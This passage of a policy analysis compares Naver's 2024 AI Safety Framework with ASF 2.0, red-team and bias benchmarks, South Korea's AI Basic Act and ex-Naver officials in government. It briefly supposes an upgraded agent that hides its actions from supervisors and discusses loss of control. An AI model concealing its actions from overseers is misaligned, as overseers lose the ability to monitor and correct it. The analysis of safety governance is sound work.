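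Under ASF 2.0, Naver would find more of the problems this agent is likely to cause. The 2024 misuse matrix might well miss an agent that quietly favours large sellers, because nobody is misusing it. But if the supplier then upgraded the model and the new one could hide its actions from the people supervising it, the 2024 schedule would give Naver a reason to examine it for this kind of problem. Under ASF 2.0, Naver would find the problem only if somebody thought to test for it while reviewing a shopping service.

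### What Naver dropped, and whether the old rules still apply

| | 2024 ASF | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | AI systems, chiefly models | Services, which may combine several models |
| Loss of control | Quarterly check of frontier AI, or after a sixfold gain | No category and no schedule |
| Misuse | Sorted by purpose and need for safeguards | Absorbed into nine classes of service risk |
| Strictest measure | Do not deploy | Impact assessment before launch, evaluation afterwards |
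| Final decision | Board | Board |

Song gave three reasons for the new version, according to 박. Naver is putting AI into more of its services, companies now combine several models in one service, and the law has changed, notably with the AI Basic Act. These are good reasons to add reviews of services, but they don't explain why Naver would stop checking models for loss of control, since it could do both.

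In ASF 2.0, Naver says it refined the misuse risks of the 2024 text into risks that arise within services, but it doesn't mention what happened to the other category. Near the end, it notes that AI agents now reason and act for their users, and it promises to examine risks "that need to be newly defined". Agents that act for people are one of the main reasons researchers worry about losing control of AI, so it was odd to leave the subject out at this point.

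ASF 2.0 more likely replaced the 2024 rules than added to them. In ASF 2.0, Naver refers to the 2024 text as "Beta", and people normally stop using a beta once the next version arrives. The old rules may still apply, though, because Naver still hosts the 2024 text and must have reissued it since March 2026. Its cover names the AI Safety Center, which did not exist before then, as the document's manager. But the reissued copy still lists the Future AI Center in its governance section, which suggests that Naver changed little beyond the cover. Naver doesn't state in either document whether the quarterly checks continue.

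### Is a framework for services enough?

There is a strong case for Naver's change of direction. 이데일리 explained in *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) that the same model carries different risks in search, shopping and weather. A wrong flood warning, for example, might do far more harm than a wrong answer about last year's rainfall. Testing one model also can't show what happens when Naver connects it to other models or to a payment system. Millions of people already use these services, and Lee (2026) reported in *Naver's AI Tab Surpasses 10 Million Users* that Naver also plans agents for health and property. If the most capable American models do not escape human control, Naver's much weaker ones probably won't either, so testing for that danger every quarter may be a poor use of a small safety team.

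But Naver also releases the weights of its SEED models, and anyone who downloads them can use them outside any service that Naver reviews. In August 2024 Naver itself linked open-source models to loss of control, because it is hard to monitor how people use them. ASF 2.0 applies to teams that develop models, but its measures depend on the domain and scope of a service, and a downloadable model has no fixed domain or scope.

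The cybersecurity project with LG is the hardest case because part of it is meant for attack. Han (2026) reported in *Naver AI Is Defensive, LG Corp. AI Is Offensive* that small security companies would get access. An attack model has a special purpose and needs strong safeguards, so the 2024 matrix would put it in the "do not deploy" cell unless Naver could first reduce the risk. ASF 2.0 would require at most an assessment before launch. The board could still refuse to release the model, but no written rule would require it to.

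Being behind the leaders is a weaker defence here, because a model well short of the frontier can still help a criminal hack into a hospital's systems, especially if its makers have trained it to attack. Naver might also argue that the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models and that its own no longer qualify. That may be correct on the wording, but Naver can't comfortably reject the frontier label for safety purposes while using it to promote its models.

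ASF 2.0 works better as an addition to the 2024 rules than as a replacement for them. The 2024 ASF already lacked measurable thresholds, and ASF 2.0 moves further from the Seoul commitments by dropping the one rule against deployment. Naver could fix much of this while keeping its focus on services. Before it releases a model's weights or opens a specialised model to customers, it could test for a short list of dangerous abilities and publish which results would stop the release.

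### How much of this does Naver carry out?

Naver's best published safety work concerns bias and offensive answers in Korean. In the 2024 ASF it names three data sets that it applies to HyperCLOVA X:

- SQuARe contains about 49,000 sensitive questions, with 42,000 acceptable answers and 46,000 unacceptable ones. Researchers generated them from news headlines with an earlier HyperCLOVA model, and people checked the results.
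- KoSBi contains about 34,000 pairs of contexts and sentences, labelled for bias against 72 groups in Korean society. When the researchers used it to filter the output of several models, biased content fell by an average of 16 percentage points.
- KoBBQ contains about 76,000 test items built from 268 templates. Many describe a situation without enough information to answer the question, so a model that picks the stereotyped person instead of "unknown" reveals a bias. The researchers adapted an American test, removed the items that made no sense in Korea and added subjects such as region of origin and educational background.

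This work supports Lee's claim that local knowledge matters for safety. An American test would probably miss prejudice against people from a particular Korean province. But none of the three data sets tests whether an AI would help with weapons or resist human control.

Naver has also run an internal red team, a group that attacks a model to find its faults, since the first half of 2021. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*, the team's members use tricks such as role-play and false premises, and Naver trains the model on what they find. By August 2024 the team was regularly testing 14 areas, including hate speech, violence, factual errors and copyright.

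On 11 April 2024, about 700 members of the public tried to find flaws in models from Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and FortyTwoMaru at an event hosted by the science ministry. They tested seven areas, including cyberattacks, illegal content and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safeguards). Naver writes in the English ASF that "we held" the challenge, while the Korean text more accurately describes it as a joint event with government bodies and other companies.

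The same month, Naver's developers reported a safety score of 67.32 for HyperCLOVA X, six to seven points above Meta's Llama 2. The score averages tests of truthfulness and bias, so it doesn't measure severe risks, and both models are now old.

In September 2026 Naver published an AI Safety Progress Report with examples of ASF 2.0 in real services, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*. 이데일리 reported that the work covered 110 separate risks and 10,000 checks. That is much more detailed than nine classes and suggests that Naver is doing more than publishing principles. But the number of checks means little unless readers also know how many the services failed, how serious the failures were and whether any delayed a launch.

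Outside sources offer little evidence of how good Naver's policy is. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, includes the 2024 ASF in its list of companies' published frontier safety policies, but the list does not rate them. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Self-Regulation Committee Releases 1st Activity Report* reported a verdict of "very excellent", but this came from Naver's own committee and concerned matters such as seller management and false reviews. Naver also discussed safety with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in November 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Meets 'AI Four Kings' Bengio*, but the meeting does not show that he endorsed its policy.

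The largest gap concerns loss of control. The 2024 schedule works out to about eight quarterly checks before ASF 2.0 appeared, but Naver does not appear to have published the method or result of any. It also does not appear to have published a test of whether HyperCLOVA X can help someone make a biochemical weapon, or a case in which the board blocked or delayed a system.

Outside testing could fill some of these gaps. Newsway reported in October 2026 that Naver and its Korean rival Kakao were combining their own checks with external ones, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing. Naver promises in ASF 2.0 to consult independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions, but it doesn't name them or commit to publishing their findings.

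## What has Naver sought from South Korean AI law, and which of its former executives now shape it?

Naver has asked the South Korean government to support its AI industry and has complained that rules restrict Korean companies more than foreign ones. It has said very little in public about the specific duties in the AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law. Two of its former executives now hold high office. Ha Jung-woo, who led AI research at Naver, is the full-time vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, and Han Seong-sook, Naver's chief executive before Choi Soo-yeon, is prime minister. Government policy has suited Naver in several ways since they entered office, but there is little evidence that either of them influenced decisions in the company's favour.

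### What the AI Basic Act requires of Naver

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers companies that develop AI and companies that build AI into their products (the law firm Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026), and Naver does both. An enforcement decree supplies the details, which the Ministry of Science and ICT set out in November 2025 in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025) reported that the ministry would keep the draft largely unchanged.

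Transparency is the duty that affects most of Naver's services. A company must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and it must clearly identify generated content that people could mistake for reality. It can give the notice in its terms of use, in a manual or on the screen, and needs none where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, later guidance is more flexible about content that stays inside a service than about content users can download or share. An answer in AI Tab might therefore need only a notice on the page, while a realistic image that users can download needs a clearer label.

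The Act places heavier duties on companies with high-impact AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and are used in an area the Act lists. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists areas that include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, loan assessment, the grading of schoolchildren and government decisions about public services. The company must manage the risks, be able to explain results, protect users and put a named person in charge of supervision. It must post the main points of these measures on its website, except for trade secrets, and keep the documents for five years.

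Naver's CareCall service can be hard to classify. A friendly weekly call is probably not high-impact AI, but a call that decides who gets a nurse might be. Naver can ask the ministry to rule on such a case, normally within 30 days, with one possible extension of another 30. The draft also treats a company that offers a service as having met its duties if the model's developer has already met them. Naver Cloud could use this provision to market its models to hospitals and public agencies, but it would have to meet those duties first.

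Separate safety duties apply to an AI system trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect basic rights. Its developer must identify, assess and reduce its risks. In January 2026 the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met these criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

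The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × *N* × *D*, shows where Naver stands. For the HyperCLOVA X with 500 billion parameters that Naver Cloud was building in 2026, the threshold works out at

*D* = 10²⁶ / (6 × 5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 33 trillion tokens

and the figure is higher if the model uses only some of its parameters on each token. A model the size of 32B Think would need about 520 trillion. The European Union's AI Act sets its own threshold at 10²⁵, which the larger model would reach with only 3.3 trillion tokens. South Korea's choice of the higher number could therefore decide whether Naver's largest model has any safety duties of this kind. If it stays below the line, no Korean law will make Naver run the loss-of-control checks that it left out of ASF 2.0.

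The Act does not cover AI used solely for national defence or security. This exemption matters more to Naver now than when parliament passed the law, because Naver Cloud has since moved into military AI.

### Small fines and a long grace period

The Act caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,300), an amount Naver made in sales every 80 seconds on average in 2025. A company that breaches the high-impact rules is fined only if it ignores a formal order to correct the problem, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a legal guide. Failing to notify users can also lead to a fine, according to Cooley.

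Even these penalties are mostly on hold. During a grace period of at least a year, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines, except in cases of serious harm such as a death or a violation of human rights. It rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, so Naver must still obey the law. But *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes ministry documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". For now the Act works mainly as a set of instructions for companies that want to comply. A large company with government customers has some reason to comply, since a public order to correct a service would hurt its reputation more than the fine would hurt its finances.

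### What Naver has said about the Act

Naver's clearest recorded view on AI law predates the Act. In August 2024 Ha, who was then in charge of AI development at Naver, told the regulatory news service MLex that he recommended the government and parliament pass narrower laws to promote the AI industry and educate users (*South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says*, 2024). He preferred this to spending their energy on an all-encompassing basic law, which parliament passed four months later.

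When members of parliament's science committee visited Naver's headquarters in February 2025, Choi said the AI summit in Paris had shown her how fiercely countries compete to protect their own companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *On-site Visit to Naver 1784 on the 19th*. She also mentioned US Vice President J.D. Vance's complaint that regulations like the EU's AI Act burden American firms. She was describing other governments and did not ask in these remarks for changes to the Korean Act, though the lawmakers could easily take them as a plea for light regulation at home.

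The Korea Internet Corporations Association, an industry body, made the most specific demands. At a parliamentary hearing the same month, its chairman, Park Seong-ho, called for regulation to be phased in and for the enforcement rules to define clearly what it covers. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reported that the request was for a grace period of two to three years, and that the industry was worried about high-impact AI, watermarks and the state's powers of investigation. The association got part of what it asked for, since the government delayed fines but not obligations. Its demands are weak evidence of what Naver wanted, because an association has to take positions that many companies can accept.

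Naver does not appear to have taken a public position of its own on the high-impact categories, the labelling rules, the compute threshold, the fines or the grace period. It may have commented privately, since the ministry consulted companies before it wrote the decree and took public comments until 22 December 2025. Naver uses the Act's high-impact areas in ASF 2.0, so it has at least planned around that part of the law.

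### Equal rules and state support

Naver's leaders have been much more open about a grievance Koreans call reverse discrimination, meaning rules that restrict domestic companies but not foreign ones. In 2020, then chief executive Han Seong-sook complained that Naver could hardly compete one-on-one with Google, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hard to Compete One-on-One with Google*. The dispute concerned a Korean rule that companies collect only the minimum personal data. Google and Facebook could obtain one broad consent for many services, but Naver and Kakao could not. A year later, Lee Hae-jin told parliament he worried that regulations aimed at American companies might end up binding Korean ones, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Hae-jin of Naver* (2021).

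The text of the AI Basic Act does not support this complaint. Its main duties apply equally to Korean and foreign companies, and it adds one for foreign AI companies with no office in South Korea. They must appoint a local representative if they had total sales of at least 1 trillion won, AI sales of at least 10 billion won or at least a million daily Korean users. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named the two companies in September 2025 as likely to be covered. Almost a year later, ZDNet Korea reported that only Anthropic had registered a representative and that the ministry was planning meetings to encourage the others. So Naver could fairly say that the state can reach Korean companies more easily. But the ministry is deferring most fines for everyone, so for now the difference does Naver little harm.

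Naver has also wanted money and infrastructure for the industry. In the 2024 interview, Ha listed France, Germany, Japan and Canada as countries offering support worth billions of dollars, and said South Korea was hesitant or unable to invest directly, according to MLex. The government has since allocated a record 9.9 trillion won, about $6.3 billion, to AI for 2026, as Yi (2026) reported in *Soon-to-be PM Han carries high expectation for AI transformation*.

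Choi's speech at the APEC CEO Summit in Gyeongju on 29 October 2025 was part of the same effort. In the excerpts that Naver published, she called AI data centres the core infrastructure for a more inclusive and sustainable AI. She compared Naver's own centre to the hall at Haeinsa, a Buddhist temple, that keeps old records for later generations. She also offered the APEC economies a partnership that would respect each nation's culture while setting common standards. The excerpts include no request for subsidies, cheaper power or faster permits, but describing data centres as infrastructure helps anyone who wants these, because governments often pay for what they regard as infrastructure.

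Public purchasing may prove worth more to Naver than any of this. Amendments to the Act, due to take effect on 21 July 2026, promote the use of AI in the public sector, and the ministry's draft rules included a procedure for confirming which AI products deserve priority in government procurement, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Naver Cloud stands to gain because it sells to public agencies, as do its Korean competitors.

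### Ha Jung-woo in government

Ha joined Naver Labs in 2015, led the company's Clova AI research group from 2017 and its AI Lab from 2020, and then headed the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud. He was also a public advocate who sometimes attended more than 40 events a month, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration*. An industry source quoted there credited him with putting sovereign AI on the policy agenda. While at Naver, he told MLex that sovereign AI was part of the company's business model.

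President Lee Jae-myung made Ha the first senior presidential secretary for AI in June 2025. Ha's tasks included making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and setting up a national computing centre. He also chaired the council of ministries' chief AI officers, which discussed the government's draft AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028.

He resigned on 28 April 2026 to run for parliament in his home city of Busan. Even a ruling-party official called the decision "out of the blue" because the government was supposed to be speeding up its AI plans, Yi (2026) reported in *Korea's top AI official set for parliament run*. He lost by 1,382 votes (41.26% to 42.96%) to Han Dong-hoon, a former leader of the conservative opposition who ran as an independent, according to The Korea Times' *Han stages comeback with Busan parliamentary by-election victory*.

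On 30 August the president's office named Ha vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, citing his expertise and his part in launching it. People with industry backgrounds also hold the other two leading AI posts, according to *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* (장, 2026). Lee Hae-min, the new presidential secretary, spent years at Google before she entered parliament, and Bae Kyung-hoon, who remains science minister, used to run LG AI Research.

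### The committee's decisions of November 2026

Ha chaired his first full meeting of the committee on 6 November, where members adopted a framework for all future AI legislation. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) describes the framework. The members were responding to an increase in bills mentioning AI. Lawmakers had introduced 477 in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the four years of the previous parliament.

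Under the framework, ministries should try to amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before they propose a new one. Rules for companies should preferably clarify existing standards rather than add duties. As an exception, the committee wants to consider a separate law for defence and security because the Act does not cover them. It also left open the possibility of a law on AI data centres. Ha said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and help citizens feel safe, the newspaper ETNews reported.

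In 2024 he advised against having an AI Act at all. His view of the Act has since changed more than his preference for promoting the industry first. There is a good argument for the framework, since hundreds of overlapping bills would burden a start-up far more than Naver. Its weakness is timing, because the committee will seek fast legislation against misuse once a danger to life, health or basic rights has become real and existing laws cannot deal with it. That may work for fake videos, where the state can learn from early cases, but it is a poor way to handle an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the first case could be a catastrophe.

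The committee may fill part of this gap through its superintelligence task force, one of seven new task forces that Ha oversees directly. By June 2027 the task force must find ten tasks to add to the AI Action Plan that would prepare the country for AI far beyond human ability. The published goal does not specify whether these tasks should keep such systems under control or ensure that South Korea has one. The two aims require different experts and sometimes opposite policies.

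Other task forces have aims that Naver would welcome. One will plan how to secure at least a trillion tokens of training data, including Korean and specialist material. Another will test at least ten combinations of Korean models and Korean AI chips, then deploy three services at five or more public or industrial sites. In October, Ha credited South Korea's rise in AI to investment in its own models and infrastructure, according to a headline in ZDNet Korea, so he now argues for sovereign AI in government, as he did at Naver.

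### Han Seong-sook as prime minister

Han began as a technology journalist and ran Naver from 2017 to 2022, as it expanded further into shopping and payments. She became minister for small businesses in 2025, and the president nominated her as prime minister on 7 June 2026. The opposition boycotted the committee report that found her qualified, but parliament confirmed her.

Supporters hope she can connect government with industry, but her power to help any one company may be limited. Hannes Mosler, a political scientist quoted in Global Finance's *Former Tech CEO Named as South Korea's 2nd Female PM*, points out that the office of prime minister is largely administrative and that her influence depends on how far the president lets her direct industrial policy. The controversies he lists from her confirmation concern property and a data breach at her ministry, not favours to Naver.

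### Has Naver gained from its former executives?

The best evidence against favouritism is that the government disqualified Naver from its AI model competition while Ha was in the president's office. If Ha tried to protect his former employer, he failed, even though the ministry could have kept Naver in the competition without breaking its own timetable.

Naver Cloud's consortium won the government's cybersecurity project weeks after Ha's return and with Han in office. The timing alone doesn't prove that either of them helped Naver, and the project also benefits LG, a direct rival. They could also serve Naver's interests without favouring it, by supporting policies that help every large Korean AI company, such as delayed fines, more public money and priority in procurement. Much of this policy would probably exist without Ha or Han, since the president campaigns for a top-three place in AI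 and former Google and LG staff hold related posts. A more serious concern is that all three leading AI officials come from companies that build AI, and may share the industry's view of which risks need legislation.

In a budget hearing on 10 November 2026, the opposition lawmaker Cho Bae-sook alleged that while Ha worked for Naver, he had been a technical adviser to the start-up Upstage and held 10,000 Upstage shares. She questioned whether Upstage's selection for the model competition was fair, and noted that Naver had been dropped. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung denied that Ha had any influence on the choice. He said experts had evaluated the teams fairly and no single person could have decided the result, according to the news site Pressian.

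Cho's reported remarks describe a possible conflict of interest but are not evidence that Ha intervened. Article 9 of the AI Basic Act already addresses such conflicts by providing for the exclusion and recusal of committee members (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025). If the committee published when Ha recuses himself from decisions about Naver or Upstage, and what shares he held while in office, the public would learn more than it can from the accusation or the denial.
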